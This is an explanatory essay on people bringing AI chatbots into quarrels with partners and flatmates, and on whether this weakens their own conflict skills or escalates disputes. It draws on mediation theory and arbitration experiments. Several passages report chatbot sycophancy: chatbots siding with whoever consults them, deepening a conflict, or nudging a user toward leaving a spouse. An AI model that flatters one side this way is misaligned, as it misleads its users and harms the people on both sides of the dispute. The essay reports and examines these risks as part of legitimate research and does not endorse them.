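# AI chatbots as third parties in personal conflicts: do they weaken people's ability to settle disputes, or escalate them?

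## How chatbots enter disputes between two people, and what critics fear

People now bring AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude into many private quarrels. They paste in a partner's messages and ask what the partner meant, ask who was in the wrong, or have the chatbot write the apology. The chatbot is then a third party, meaning a person or machine that enters a dispute between two others. Software companies encourage some of this. Microsoft's *AI help for living with roommates peacefully* (2025) recommends AI to "facilitate calm discussions and propose fair compromises" at home. One in five Americans aged 18 to 29 have used chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to a Pew survey that The Next Web covered in *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026).

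Critics have two main worries. The first is that people who lean on a chatbot may get worse at settling conflicts themselves. The second is that people who treat a chatbot as a judge may start competing for its approval, which would make the quarrel longer and more heated.

### One quarrel, five roles

Suppose two flatmates, Dana and Joe, are arguing about cleaning, as they have before. Dana has cleaned the kitchen four weekends in a row and is sick of it. Joe works nights, pays more of the rent, and points out that nobody asked Dana to scrub the oven. A chatbot could enter the dispute in at least five ways.

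They could ask it who is right. The chatbot then becomes a referee, a third party that the disputants treat as ruling on who is right, whether or not the ruling binds them. Deccan Chronicle's *Couples Call ChatGPT To Clear the Air* describes couples who want mediation, validation and "sometimes, even a verdict" from ChatGPT. The role depends more on the disputants than on the software. Even a chatbot that gives a balanced answer can become the referee if Dana reads out only the half that favours her.

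They could instead ask it to act as a mediator, a third party who helps both sides reach their own agreement but has no power to decide. In *The couples using ChatGPT as their therapist*, Volpe describes a disagreement between Nick Sadler, a film producer, and his wife. He thought of Saturday as empty time, but she had put a short hangout on the calendar. Sadler opened a group chat with ChatGPT and told it to act as a neutral mediator. It told the couple that they had "a classification problem" more than a problem of respect, and it suggested a question for next time: "Is this an idea, or are we locking this in?" *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (Wang and Luppi, 2026), an analysis of 131 public posts, videos and articles about AI in romantic communication, includes a couple more like Dana and Joe. Stuck in a recurring argument about chores, they switched on ChatGPT's voice mode and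 asked it to "translate" each side to the other. The woman liked it because "neither of us had to be the bad guy".

A chatbot acting as a mediator may well also judge the dispute, as a referee would. When ChatGPT told the Sadlers that respect was not the main problem, it more or less cleared both of them. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025), which concerns AI in hostile online threads, splits mediation into two subtasks. The model first judges the thread, picking out unfair claims, emotional triggers and points of escalation, and assessing how fair each person's arguments are. It then writes a steering message, which is meant to lower the hostility and may or may not draw on that judgment. The effect on the quarrel depends on whether the judgment reaches the people in it.

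Dana might also send Joe whatever the chatbot writes instead of writing to him herself. The extreme case is a proxy agent, an AI that argues for one side in that person's place. Wang and Luppi quote a wife who learned that her husband had used ChatGPT for "every apology he's made to me over the past several months". ChatGPT was not a full proxy, because he still sent the messages himself, but he had left most of the talking to it.

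A coach helps a person prepare for or conduct the conversation without judging the dispute. In *ConflictLens*, Chun, Zhang and Xia (2025) describe a coach they built. The user uploads a real conflict, gets an evaluation of the behaviour in it, marks their own negative behaviours, and then practises handling the conflict differently in a simulated conversation. Joe could use it to rehearse saying that he is exhausted without calling Dana a martyr.

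Joe could also use the chatbot as a private confidant, telling it about the dispute to feel better. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, describes a man who told an AI character called Rick that his wife of 20 years had cheated on him. Another participant talked to a character called Psychologist, mostly about conflicts with a boyfriend. Chatbots used as confidants tend to start giving advice too. Rick suggested, among other advice, that leaving might help the man heal.

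People move between these roles mostly without noticing. Sadler, who brought in ChatGPT as a neutral mediator, had also used it privately to find the weak points in his own arguments and to draft apologies to his wife, with deliberate mistakes so that she wouldn't suspect. All of this would count as a single yes on a survey question about whether someone "uses AI in conflicts". Some uses don't create a third party. Wang and Luppi consider software that fixes spelling an instrument, which becomes a third party when it starts interpreting the partner, assessing the situation and proposing what to say.

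### Shared and one-sided use

Chatbot use can also be shared or one-sided. In shared use, both disputants know of the chatbot and give it their accounts. In one-sided use, only one of them consults it, and it gets only that person's account. A mediator requires shared use, while a confidant is almost always used one-sidedly. A referee or a coach can be used either way. A verdict that Dana gets alone and brings to Joe is based only on her account, unlike one they request together.

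The chatbot has only what Dana types, which will include the four weekends but may leave out the rent. A mutual friend would know about the night shifts, or could ask. Chatbots can also be sycophantic, tending to agree with or flatter their users. An expert in Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025), a reporter's account of using ChatGPT as a couple's counsellor, said that a chatbot may be unable to hold people accountable if they don't give it the necessary details, and that talking to it "never forces me back to deal with the issue with the person". The reporter had a better experience when she pasted in a message from her partner and asked what was missing on her end. She found the answer revelatory. Someone using a chatbot alone can therefore include the other person's words, but still chooses which words to include and what to ask.

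One participant in *ASIDE* (2026), a study of how couples reflect after a conflict, warned that when partners consult chatbots separately, they end up with "two AIs analyzing the conflict" but get no closer to understanding each other. She said her partner's chatbot, which heard only his account, "kept exaggerating and deepening the conflict". Wang and Luppi quote a line from another study, Tseng and Liang's *Chat, Should I Leave Him?* (2026), in which a partner announces, "my AI says you've been a bad boyfriend". *Chat, Should I Leave Him?* draws on 90 prompts from 25 people who take relationship questions to AI, and on interviews with 17. It lists sycophancy and over-reliance among the risks that these users try to manage.

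The other person in the dispute may not know that a chatbot is involved. Wang and Luppi call this a covert triad, in which one partner thinks the conversation is between two people while the other knows there is a third party. Some partners find out mid-argument, like the man who told *Vice* that he felt "ambushed with the thoughts and opinions of a robot". Others find out later and more painfully, like the husband in Futurism's *Poison Tongue* who traces the return of long-settled arguments to his wife's private sessions with ChatGPT.

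Product design favours one-sided use, since most chatbots give each person a separate account. In *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI invited people to bring friends and family into one conversation with the model. Sadler used this feature, but OpenAI has since retired it, and nobody could start or join a group chat from July 9, 2026 (*Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*). Two people can still pass a phone back and forth or talk to the chatbot together in voice mode, but they have to arrange that themselves, usually when they are already annoyed with each other.

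### Why a chatbot's verdict is not an award

A chatbot's verdict isn't binding, unlike the decision of an arbitrator, a third party whose ruling, called an award, both sides must follow. Joe would have to clean the oven if he lost in arbitration, but he can ignore a verdict from ChatGPT, say that Dana phrased the question unfairly, or ask Claude and come back with the opposite answer. The verdict can end the quarrel only if Joe finds it persuasive or is too tired to go on. Otherwise it gives them something else to argue about.

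Researchers on human disputes have long studied a third party's power to impose an agreement as a separate variable. *Third party characteristics and intergroup conflict resolution* (1980) reports a laboratory experiment in which some negotiators expected a third party who could force an agreement if they deadlocked, and others expected one who could only recommend one. A chatbot can only recommend, so findings about arbitrators apply to it only where they depend on someone passing judgment, not on that judgment being final.

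### The two fears and what they rest on

The clearest recent statement of both fears comes from people who build AI tools for couples. In *SpeakSoftly*, published in April 2026, Chan, Lan and colleagues present a chat app that catches aggressive messages during a couple's text argument and suggests revisions. They did not build a chatbot mediator because, they write, such chatbots risk "fostering over-reliance that diminishes couples' capacity for independent resolution" and being "perceived as referees whose judgments may intensify competition and further escalate conflict". They argue that partners who see the chatbot as an authoritative referee can start competing over who is right, which feeds the verbal aggression it was supposed to reduce.

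These are design rationales that the team did not set out to test. Its trial, with 18 couples, compared three versions of the coaching app, and the team left long-term effects to future work. Support for the rationales therefore depends on the three citations.

On over-reliance, Chan and colleagues cite one study, *Role of Third Party Interference in Marital Stability among Married adults in Nigeria*, by Adebayo and colleagues (2024). It concerns relatives, friends and professional counsellors, and it lists lost autonomy and dependence on outside advice among the dangers of their involvement, and support in a crisis among the benefits. Its remedies include professional counselling, which is itself a form of third-party involvement. On escalation, they cite a 2000 article by Renate Klein and Robert Milardo on the support and criticism that couples get from informal third parties, and a 1985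 article by Jeffrey Rubin on third-party intervention in family conflict. *Importance of a few good friends* (2024), a paper on marital conflict and stress hormones, cites the Klein and Milardo article for a more positive point, that friends and relatives act as a sounding board.

All three sources are about people, so applying them to chatbots is an analogy. The fears may still be right, but chatbots could prove less harmful than the comparison suggests, or more. A chatbot has no family ties to protect and responds only when someone opens it, so it might interfere less than a mother-in-law who has a stake in the marriage, remembers past quarrels and often arrives uninvited. But it is also available at any hour, however often the same complaint comes up, so people might come to depend on it faster than they would on any relative.

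Other writers also worry about over-reliance. Keeler and Murphy (2026), in *Chatbots and human-human relationships*, describe a "use it or lose it" possibility, in which people who rely on chatbots to smooth their social interactions could lose some of their ability to get along with others. With appropriate caution, they list it as one of four potential harms that need research. Khalifa (2026) raises a similar question in the *Marie Claire* article *AI Knows All Our Relationship Problems. Is That an Issue?* Anecdotes are easy to find on both sides. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called apathy worries about "the outsourcing of interpersonal conflict resolution", and describes acquaintances who asked ChatGPT whether a parent or partner was gaslighting them, eventually got a yes, and badly damaged the relationship. On the same page, a parent says their daughter credits the chatbot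 with calming her down after arguments at home.

Chatbots could plausibly escalate a dispute by blaming one side. According to *The role of caucusing in community mediation*, disputants who need to find their own solutions usually have to feel some shared responsibility for the problem and be able to make tentative offers without looking weak. If a chatbot says Joe is in the wrong in his dispute with Dana, she no longer has a reason to share the blame, and any offer from him looks like a confession. But chatbots also often say that both people have a point, which might make it easier for them to share responsibility and make offers.

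### What would count as evidence

The two fears need separate tests because either could prove true without the other. A couple might settle every quarrel calmly with the help of a good chatbot mediator, but become unable to settle one without it. If a bad mediator started a shouting match instead, the couple might give up chatbots for good and never come to depend on them.

Over-reliance means turning to the chatbot so much that one's own skill or willingness to resolve conflict declines. Testing for it requires observing how people handle later conflicts without the tool. Heavy use alone does not establish over-reliance, since someone who practises with a chatbot coach every evening may need it less after a few months. Ideally, researchers would randomly assign some couples to use a chatbot in their arguments for a few months and others to go without. They would then take the chatbot away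 and observe whether couples in each group raise the next problem with each other, listen, make offers and settle it. Without random assignment, researchers could not tell whether heavy chatbot use made people worse at handling conflict or whether people who already argued badly used chatbots more.

Escalation means a rise in hostility, in the size of demands or in the length of a dispute. The natural comparison is the same dispute with no third party. A before-and-after measure could mislead, because many quarrels cool by themselves and people may bring in a chatbot just as things are getting worse. Testing the referee fear also requires a comparison with a third party who does not judge. If Dana and Joe get angrier with a chatbot that rules than with one that only helps them talk, the ruling is the likely cause. If both versions make them angrier, the cause may be the presence of any outsider.

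*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares AI mediators with novice human mediators in a simulated dispute between a buyer and a seller, to see which are better at dampening escalatory spirals. This comparison can show whether AI mediates better than a beginner, but not whether it works better than leaving the two sides alone. Testing that would require disputes without a mediator, like those in the older collection of dialogues from which the study took its scenario.

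Much of the enthusiasm for chatbots in relationships rests on whether users liked them, which is easier to find out than whether the chatbots helped. In *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), couples who had used a shared chatbot described it as a neutral facilitator that encouraged them to validate each other's feelings instead of fixating on who was right. This is encouraging and bears directly on the fear that a chatbot will act as a referee, but it is the couples' opinion of the tool and doesn't show how their next argument went.

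Users' satisfaction with a chatbot can even rise as the harm does. McMaster University's *Why people are turning to AI first for relationship advice* points to research in which users who felt close to a chatbot reported both higher satisfaction and a stronger intention to use it again. Someone whose own skills were slipping would have good reason to be grateful for the help. Satisfaction ratings can also miss escalation, particularly when only one person in the dispute uses the chatbot. Suppose Dana asks a chatbot who is right in a dispute with Joe, and it sides with Dana, who rates the conversation highly. That evening Dana sends Joe a colder message than usual, but the rating doesn't reflect its effect on him because he never saw the conversation.

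## Theories of how an outside party changes a dispute

A third party can change a dispute just by being present. In "Mediation", a chapter of *The Dynamics of Conflict Resolution*, the mediator Bernard Mayer writes that people usually tone down their most adversarial behaviour around a mediator because they have to make room for someone they have no quarrel with. A third party's presence can also sometimes make people feel safe enough to express what they had been holding back. People may feel no need to behave well in front of a chatbot, so it might not calm them in the way a mediator does.

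Most theories concern what happens once the outsider takes a position, or once people expect the outsider to take one. Chan and colleagues fear a contest over who is right. Such a contest could sustain itself, since they note that verbal aggression by one partner tends to go with verbal aggression by the other. Bush and Folger (2010) note in *Transformative Mediation* that the social psychologist Jeffrey Rubin and his colleagues gave fear, blame and anger a central role in escalation. If Rubin and his colleagues were right, an outsider who acts as a referee is risky because refereeing mostly involves assigning blame.

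### Conceding without losing face

People often hold out because backing down looks weak, even when they could live with the compromise. A third party can make backing down easier. Pruitt and Johnson (1970), in *Mediation as an aid to face saving in negotiation*, studied 96 undergraduates and found that negotiators made substantial concessions when a mediator suggested settling halfway between their positions. They also felt less weak about conceding when the mediator intervened. For example, Joe could agree to clean every other weekend because a mediator proposed it, which feels different from giving in to Dana.

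The prospect of a third party may have the opposite effect. *Style of third party intervention, face-saving and bargaining behavior* (Johnson and Tullar, 1972) compared bargainers who expected no third party with others who expected a non-binding suggestion, a binding decision, or a choice between the bargainers' own proposals. When the need to save face was high, bargainers were more conciliatory if they expected nobody to step in. This is compatible with Pruitt and Johnson's result, because a proposal already on the table gives people something to accept, whereas an outsider who has yet to speak gives them an audience and perhaps a reason to wait. If so, saying "let's see what ChatGPT says" to a proud flatmate who was about to make an offer may lead them to hold it back.

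An outsider could also interrupt a settlement already under way. Pruitt and Johnson found that negotiators conceded more when the other negotiator had moved toward agreement rapidly rather than slowly. Two people who are making concessions can apparently encourage each other to continue, so a mediator who stops them to hear both stories from the beginning might do harm.

### Triangles and alliances

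When a third person joins a quarrel, two people can side against one. Researchers often study family conflict in pairs, but some family-systems theorists, who focus on relationships within a family more than on its individual members, think the group of three is a basic unit too, according to Vuchinich, Emery and Cassidy (1988), in *Family Members as Third Parties in Dyadic Family Conflict*. Family therapists use the term triangulation when two people under strain draw in a third. This can ease tension between the two, since one of them can now complain to someone else, but the complaint no longer reaches the person who could do something about it. If the third person takes a side, the other person is outnumbered and may have to answer new criticisms as well as the original complaint.

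Unlike a chatbot, a sister who sides with Dana still has to face Joe at dinner, which gives her a reason to be moderate. But Joe can easily get a chatbot of his own, so the likely result is two rival alliances, as with the couple in *ASIDE* whose separate chatbots each analysed the conflict.

Keeping outsiders away can also favour one side, if one person has more power. Kramer, Perozynski and Chung (1999) report that researchers disagreed about whether parents should step into fights between siblings. Those in favour cited a study of four-year-olds with two-year-old siblings. When parents stayed out, the older children dominated the younger ones, and the children broke rules of fairness. Adults can have the same problem. If Joe usually gets his way because he pays more of the rent, a third party who helps Dana put her case might make the argument fairer, but would probably also make it longer.

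### Control over the process and over the decision

A third party can take two kinds of control from disputants: control over which evidence and arguments get heard (process control) and control over the outcome (decision control). The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker made control over evidence central to *A Theory of Procedure* (1978). *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* (Sevier, 2020) explains that they distinguished inquisitorial procedures, in which the decision maker controls the evidence, from adversarial ones, in which the disputants mostly do. They thought inquisitorial procedures suit disputes about what is true, and adversarial ones suit disputes about how to divide something justly. For example, whether Joe promised to clean on Saturday is a question of truth, but how much cleaning he owes when he pays more rent is mostly a question of justice.

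Sevier tested these ideas in three experiments. People did associate inquisitorial procedures with accuracy and adversarial ones with fair process. They were also more willing to accept a tribunal and its decision when the procedure matched the kind of dispute. The experiments concern courts, and people may well care less about procedure in everyday disputes, such as those between flatmates.

By this standard, a chatbot makes a bad inquisitor because it can't inspect the oven or ask the neighbours. It could do better as an adversarial forum if both people put their case to it. When Dana consults it alone, she has all the process control, so Joe would have little reason to accept the answer as fair, even if it were well reasoned and correct.

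Both flatmates keep decision control, which counts in the chatbot's favour. Mayer argues that people with a significant say in a decision are more likely to make it work and less likely to sabotage it. This is also the usual argument for mediation over arbitration.

### Mediation that aims at more than a settlement

Bush and Folger go further and argue that agreement isn't the main thing people want from a mediator. In their view, the worst part of a conflict is how it makes people treat themselves and each other. Conflict makes each person feel weak, meaning confused, indecisive and no longer in control. It also makes them self-absorbed, so they become suspicious and closed to the other's point of view. The two states reinforce each other. The weaker Dana feels, the more hostile she gets, and when Joe responds in kind she feels weaker still. Bush and Folger think this loop is what other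 scholars mean by escalation.

In transformative mediation, Bush and Folger's approach, the mediator tries to help people reverse the loop through two kinds of shift. "Empowerment" is a move from weakness to strength, in which people become calmer, clearer and more decisive. "Recognition" is a move from self-absorption to responsiveness, in which they become more open to the other person and understand them better. The disputants make these shifts themselves, and Bush and Folger say the shifts can happen without a mediator.

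This theory suggests how over-reliance on chatbots could weaken people's ability to settle disputes. Bush and Folger argue that without such shifts, people can reach an agreement and still come away less confident in their competence and less able to trust others. A chatbot could draw up an excellent cleaning rota for Dana and Joe and leave them no better at living together. It could also help with empowerment, for example by asking Dana what she wants. Recognition seems harder to get from a private chat, although a chatbot could at least ask her how the week looks to someone who works nights.

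As evidence for their theory, Bush and Folger cite a study in which people described conflict through metaphors, and almost all the negative ones expressed powerlessness or alienation from the other person. They also cite research on workplace mediation at the US Postal Service, which adopted their model, where people named a change in the interaction as one of their most important reasons for using mediation. But they concede that explaining why people care so much about these things takes them into "belief or ideology". In a later article, *Transformative Mediation* (2014), they say that the two ideas came from watching people in mediation, who noticed the shifts themselves. Critics have objected that a theory about moral growth should have drawn on research into human development. It seems fairly safe to say that conflict makes people feel weak and closed, but whether they want this fixed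 more than they want the dispute settled probably depends on the dispute, since someone who is owed a deposit may just want the money back.

### How expecting a judge can chill concessions

The chilling effect occurs when disputants concede less because they expect a third party to decide. Economists who study arbitration have a simple model of why this might happen, which Armstrong (2004), in *A Comparison of Arbitration Procedures for Risk Averse Disputants*, sets out along with its rivals. The judge averages a personal view of the case with the two sides' claims:

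award = w·f + (1 − w)·(a + b)/2

Here f is the figure the judge considers fair, a and b are the two claims, and w is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the judge gives to f.

Suppose Dana and Joe are moving out, and Dana wants money for the cleaning she did. They agree to let a judge decide, who thinks $200 is fair and uses w = 0.5. If Dana claims $300 and Joe offers $100, the midpoint is $200, so the award is also $200. If Dana claims $400 instead, the midpoint rises to $250 and the award to $225, so she gets $25 more by claiming $100 more.

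Joe can do the same in the other direction. If he cuts his offer to zero, the midpoint and the award both go back to $200. Neither of them has gained anything, but the gap between them has grown from $200 to $400. Neither wants to back down first, because whoever moves $100 while the other stays put loses $50.

Armstrong proves that as long as the judge gives the claims some fixed weight and treats them equally, each side's best strategy is to keep making more extreme claims, without limit. This is true even of disputants who hate risk. Real people would presumably stop somewhere, perhaps out of embarrassment. Armstrong also points out that such extreme claims are unlikely to contain information that helps settle the dispute.

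The same arithmetic discourages concessions before the hearing. If Dana lowers her claim to $250 to get a deal and Joe refuses, the judge may treat $250 as her claim, so it is safer for her to concede nothing. In Kritikos's experiments, reported in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, bargainers failed to agree more often when an arbitrator could choose any award than when there was no arbitrator.

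A sensible judge might discount extreme claims. In one model that Armstrong describes, w increases as the claims move apart. Suppose that Joe stays at $100 and that the judge raises w to 0.8 when Dana claims $400. The award is then $210, so exaggerating earns her only $10. If she claims $600 and the judge raises w to 0.95, she gets $207.50, less than if she had claimed $400. Bazerman and Farber, in *Arbitrator Decision Making*, found that arbitrators behave roughly like this, giving more weight to the facts of the case and less to the offers when the offers were far apart. The offers still had some influence, so exaggeration could help a party, but only up to a point.

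A judge can award an amount halfway between two claims without trying to split the difference. Farber (1981), in *Splitting-the-Difference in Interest Arbitration*, argues that disputants tend to place their claims on either side of the award they expect. If Dana and Joe both expect the judge to award $200, they may claim $300 and $100. An award of $200 then looks like a lazy compromise, although the judge may never have considered the midpoint.

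Another remedy is to change the rules. In final-offer arbitration, the judge must choose one of the two claims, and presumably chooses the one closer to the amount he or she considers fair. If Joe offers $100 and Dana claims $400, a judge who thinks $200 is fair will choose Joe's figure. Dana loses by exaggerating, since she would have won with $290. This threat would push the two sides all the way to agreement, as some early supporters hoped, if both knew exactly what the judge considered fair. Usually they have to guess, and then each side does best to leave some distance between the claims. Armstrong's analysis still favours final-offer arbitration over the ordinary kind.

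### Dependence and learning

The narcotic effect is the tendency of people who have used a third party once to need one again. The term comes from labour relations, where some unions and employers seemed to return to arbitration round after round, and researchers have looked for the effect in bargaining records. One reason to expect it is that people who hand over their disputes get less practice at settling them, which is the "use it or lose it" worry that Keeler and Murphy raise about chatbots. Another is that people may find a third party useful to blame. A union leader can tell members that the arbitrator was unreasonable, and someone who gives way in an argument about chores can tell himself that he did so only because of ChatGPT.

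Cost and embarrassment limit how much people rely on human third parties. Mayer writes that people are very resistant to admitting that they need help, and that much of the resistance to mediation comes from this. Chatbots cost little, and people can use them without admitting to anyone that they need help, so the narcotic effect, if it exists, could be stronger with chatbots. But easy access also has an advantage. Mayer thinks that when people can only settle a conflict alone or hand it over completely, they are more likely to let it get out of proportion before looking outside for help. With a chatbot, they might get help while the dispute is still minor.

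The contrary idea is that people learn from a good third party and so need one less. A mediator who keeps asking "what would you like to happen instead?" may teach both people to ask it themselves. Research on parents offers some support. *Mediation as a method of parent intervention* reports that parents' intervention made children's conflicts less intense and increased the children's reasoning. When mothers reasoned with a child about other people, the child tended to handle conflicts with friends more constructively later on. When the reasoning centred on the child's own interests, the child tended to handle them less constructively. The findings about mothers' reasoning are correlations, so considerate families may produce both reasoning about others and children who get on with their friends. They still suggest that what a third party talks about matters, as well as whether there is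 one.

Young children may also need help that adults don't. Kramer and colleagues cite the view that small children lack the skills to manage conflict and depend on their parents to do it. Most adults already have some of these skills, so they have less to learn from outside help and could lose more of them through lack of practice.

Learning from a mediator also requires doing some of the work. Dana gets practice if she watches a chatbot turn an accusation into a request and then tries it herself in person. If she just pastes the chatbot's version into a message to Joe, the message improves, but she may not learn to write one herself. She could still learn from the example, as people often do without being asked to practise, but she can send the message without learning anything.

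### When the verdict binds nobody

A chatbot can't make Joe pay, so Dana has much less money to gain by exaggerating. Suppose Joe would follow only one chatbot verdict in five. The extra $25 that Dana could get from a judge by raising her claim would then be worth about $5 on average. If she only wants money, that is hardly enough reason to lie to a flatmate.

If a chatbot worked like the judge in the formula but was given only Dana's claim, it would average f with her figure alone. At w = 0.5, raising her claim by $100 would then raise the verdict by $50, twice as much as before, with no counterclaim from Joe to offset it. The chatbot's idea of a fair figure would also come from her account. The remedies for exaggeration don't work well either, since a chatbot can't detect that two claims are far apart, or choose the more reasonable one, when it has seen only one. Dana needn't be dishonest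 for this to matter, because the annoyance people usually feel during an argument is enough to skew her claim.

Other mechanisms don't require the power to impose an outcome. In Pruitt and Johnson's experiment, a mediator helped people save face just by making a suggestion. People can come to rely on advice as easily as on orders, and a third party can be an ally without any authority. Disputants may also treat an adviser as a judge. Mayer observes that when mediators have more power over the outcome, including when they only give advisory opinions, people naturally treat them as decision makers and approach them with more caution. A chatbot asked who is right is close to an advisory mediator, although it's unclear whether people are cautious with it.

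The fear that a chatbot will act as a referee also assumes that disputants care about being declared right. According to Mayer, they often do, and simply want the mediator to hear their side and then convince everyone else of it. Someone who wants this will value a favorable verdict even if it isn't binding. Dana can win the argument about whether Joe is selfish without getting any money or a clean kitchen, and losing it can upset Joe enough that he stops speaking to her.

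How much people care about a chatbot's verdict probably varies with the subject of the dispute. If Dana and Joe mainly want to know who cleans next weekend, a non-binding verdict is a proposal they can accept or reject. If they are arguing about who has been the worse flatmate, they can't both win, and each has a reason to bring up more of the past. That makes it harder to feel the shared responsibility that, according to *The role of caucusing in community mediation*, lets people turn from past difficulties to what would satisfy them both in future. A chatbot's verdict is therefore likely to be most dangerous in quarrels about blame, which are also where people are most tempted to ask for one.

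## Judges and mediators in bargaining experiments and labour records

Labour experts in the 1960s disagreed about compulsory arbitration. Some thought it would undermine bargaining (a "chilling effect"), while others thought people would hurry to settle before an outsider did it for them. In a thesis on deadlocked negotiations, Bigoness had pairs bargain under high or low conflict, with no third party, mediation, voluntary arbitration or compulsory arbitration. Pairs with no third party settled the most contracts (11), which fits the chilling effect. But mediation did worst of the three kinds of intervention, and the threat of a ruling can't explain that because mediators can't impose one.

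Two experiments from 1972 fit the chilling effect less well. Bigoness reports that Johnson and Pruitt found arbitration worked better than mediation among people expecting a third party. In Johnson and Tullar's experiment, among bargainers with little need to save face, those who expected a binding decision were the most conciliatory. Perhaps they preferred reaching their own deal to having a stranger impose one.

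### What happens when disagreement gets cheaper

Economists later ran bargaining experiments with money at stake. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990) had pairs divide a sum under several sets of rules. They drew the arbitrator's idea of a fair award from the same distribution under each set of rules, so that the arbitrator was always equally hard to predict. Pairs failed to agree much less often when there was no arbitrator and they would lose the whole sum if they failed. They also failed less often when the arbitrator's awards varied more, presumably because arbitration was then a bigger gamble.

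In the same experiment, final-offer arbitration, in which the judge must choose one of the two claims, produced at least as many disputes as ordinary arbitration. In Kritikos's experiments, by contrast, about 10% of negotiations failed with no arbitrator and a third failed with an ordinary one, but final-offer arbitration raised the failure rate only slightly. Most of the evidence seems to favour ordinary arbitration. *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) describes a line of experiments in which it led to fewer disputes than final-offer arbitration. Researchers on both sides agree that pairs settle more often without an arbitrator.

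Bolton and Katok (1998), in *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect*, looked more closely at why. They paired students anonymously for 12 rounds of bargaining over 100 chips, worth 24 cents each, and paid everyone for one round chosen by lottery. Both students proposed a split at the same time. If the proposals didn't match, each student chose whether to accept the other's proposal or insist on their own. If both insisted, the round ended in a dispute. In some pairs, both students then got nothing. In others, a simulated arbitrator gave each student about 45 chips, slightly less than an even split, so both could do better by agreeing.

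Four more groups bargained without an arbitrator for six rounds and then got one. The arbitrators differed in how much they typically awarded.

| After a dispute | Pairs | Disputes, rounds 1–6 | Disputes, rounds 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both get nothing throughout | 25 | 18% | 7% |
| Arbitrator throughout, about 45 chips each | 25 | 37% | 22% |
| Arbitrator from round 7, about 45 each | 27 | 20% | 40% |
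| Arbitrator from round 7, about 40 each | 27 | 12% | 22% |
| Arbitrator from round 7, about 50 each on average | 26 | 13% | 44% |
| Arbitrator from round 7, about 65 to one and 35 to the other | 26 | 14% | 67% |

Disputes rose whenever an arbitrator was introduced. They rose least when going to arbitration cost the pair 20 chips in total, and most when the arbitrator favoured one side. The favoured student could expect about 65 chips from a dispute and had little reason to accept half. When these pairs did settle, the deals shifted towards the favoured student. This group most resembles Dana and Joe when Dana has good reason to think the chatbot will side with her.

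However, students who expected an arbitrator didn't open with more extreme demands. At the start, the gap between the two proposals averaged about 20 chips with or without one. That makes sense because the simulated arbitrator ignored the claims, so exaggerating couldn't raise the award, whereas it can in the model where the judge averages the claims with a personal view. But students who expected an arbitrator insisted on their proposals more often and were slower to soften them after a dispute. Bolton and Katok attribute the insisting to students having less to lose if they failed to agree.

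A chatbot's verdict doesn't reduce the loss from failing to agree in the same way. If Dana and Joe can't agree, the kitchen stays dirty whatever ChatGPT's verdict is, whereas the students got their 45 chips. The best-supported cause of chilling in these experiments therefore mostly doesn't apply to non-binding advice. It could still apply a little, because someone who gets sympathy from a chatbot after every argument may find the quarrel easier to live with and feel less pressure to settle it.

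In the same experiment, the student whose proposal was closer to an even split was much more stubborn than the other. Even when the two proposals almost matched, the student with the fairer one insisted on it about 67% of the time without an arbitrator and 82% with one, compared with 13% and 31% for the other student. If people refuse to compromise when they know their claim is the fairer one, a chatbot that tells a user she is being perfectly reasonable could make her refuse too. This is only a guess, because nobody told these students they were being reasonable.

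### A mediator who could rule

Students who split chips with a stranger have no shared past to argue about, unlike people who take real disputes to mediation. Studies of real disputes include that history, but *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court* points out that few have assigned cases to mediation or court at random, so an apparent benefit of mediation may come from the kind of people who end up in it.

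McGillicuddy, Welton and Pruitt (1987), in *Third-Party Intervention*, randomly assigned cases at a community mediation centre to one of three procedures. In straight mediation, the hearing ended if the two sides couldn't agree. In the second procedure, the mediator would become the arbitrator and impose a decision if they couldn't agree. In the third, someone who hadn't attended the hearing would decide instead.

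The experiment took place at the Dispute Settlement Center of Western New York, and a companion paper, *The role of caucusing in community mediation*, describes the cases. Friends and former friends, ex-lovers, neighbours, relatives and coworkers brought disputes about money, behaviour, the return of property, and visits to children. Typically one of them had gone to Buffalo City Court to seek a warrant against the other, and a court officer had suggested mediation. The mediators were volunteers with 40 hours of training. Two observers recorded each hearing as it happened, one covering what the mediator said and the other what the disputants said. They had 26 categories for the disputants alone, such as asking a hostile question or proposing a new idea.

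Disputants whose mediator had the power to rule on the dispute were less hostile, less competitive and did more problem solving than those who had mediation alone. Disputants who knew that someone other than the mediator would rule fell between the two groups.

This is close to the opposite of what the referee fear predicts. Knowing that the person listening might soon decide who won improved the disputants' behaviour. McGillicuddy and colleagues explain the results by the motives that each version created. One plausible motive is to make a good impression on the person who may decide, and another is to avoid losing control of the outcome. If only the second mattered, it shouldn't have made much difference who would rule, since both versions took the decision away from the disputants. The better behaviour in front of the future judge suggests that being watched mattered as well. But mediators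 who would hand the case to someone else were also less involved throughout the session, which could have produced the same difference.

The observers recorded only 36 experimental hearings, about a dozen for each version if the cases divided evenly, so one or two explosive hearings could have affected a version's results. The observers probably also knew which version they were watching, since mediators explained the ground rules at the start. Many disputants refused to fill in questionnaires, and the researchers had trouble reaching people months later, so they couldn't properly measure satisfaction or whether people kept to their agreements, and the result covers only how people behaved during the hearings. Every hearing had a mediator, so the experiment can't show whether any of these people would have done better alone.

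Still, the experiment is unusually relevant, because the disputes were real and some were between people who had been close. Its results make it hard to argue that people always fight harder when a third party has the power to judge them. How far they apply to chatbots depends on why the disputants behaved well. Joe might be polite to a mediator who could make him pay, but ChatGPT can't do that. It also can't watch him if Dana consults it alone, and she could leave out that she shouted at him for twenty minutes. At the Buffalo centre, people who met the mediator without the other side present criticised the other person more. The closest parallel to the experiment would be a voice conversation that Dana and Joe both join, and in which both care how the chatbot judges them.

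The timing of the ruling also matters. The Buffalo mediators worked towards an agreement first and ruled only if the talks failed, so nobody had lost during the talks. A person who asks a chatbot "who's right?" gets a ruling straight away, and the other person may hear it in the middle of the argument. People who behave well in the hope of winning may stop once they have lost.

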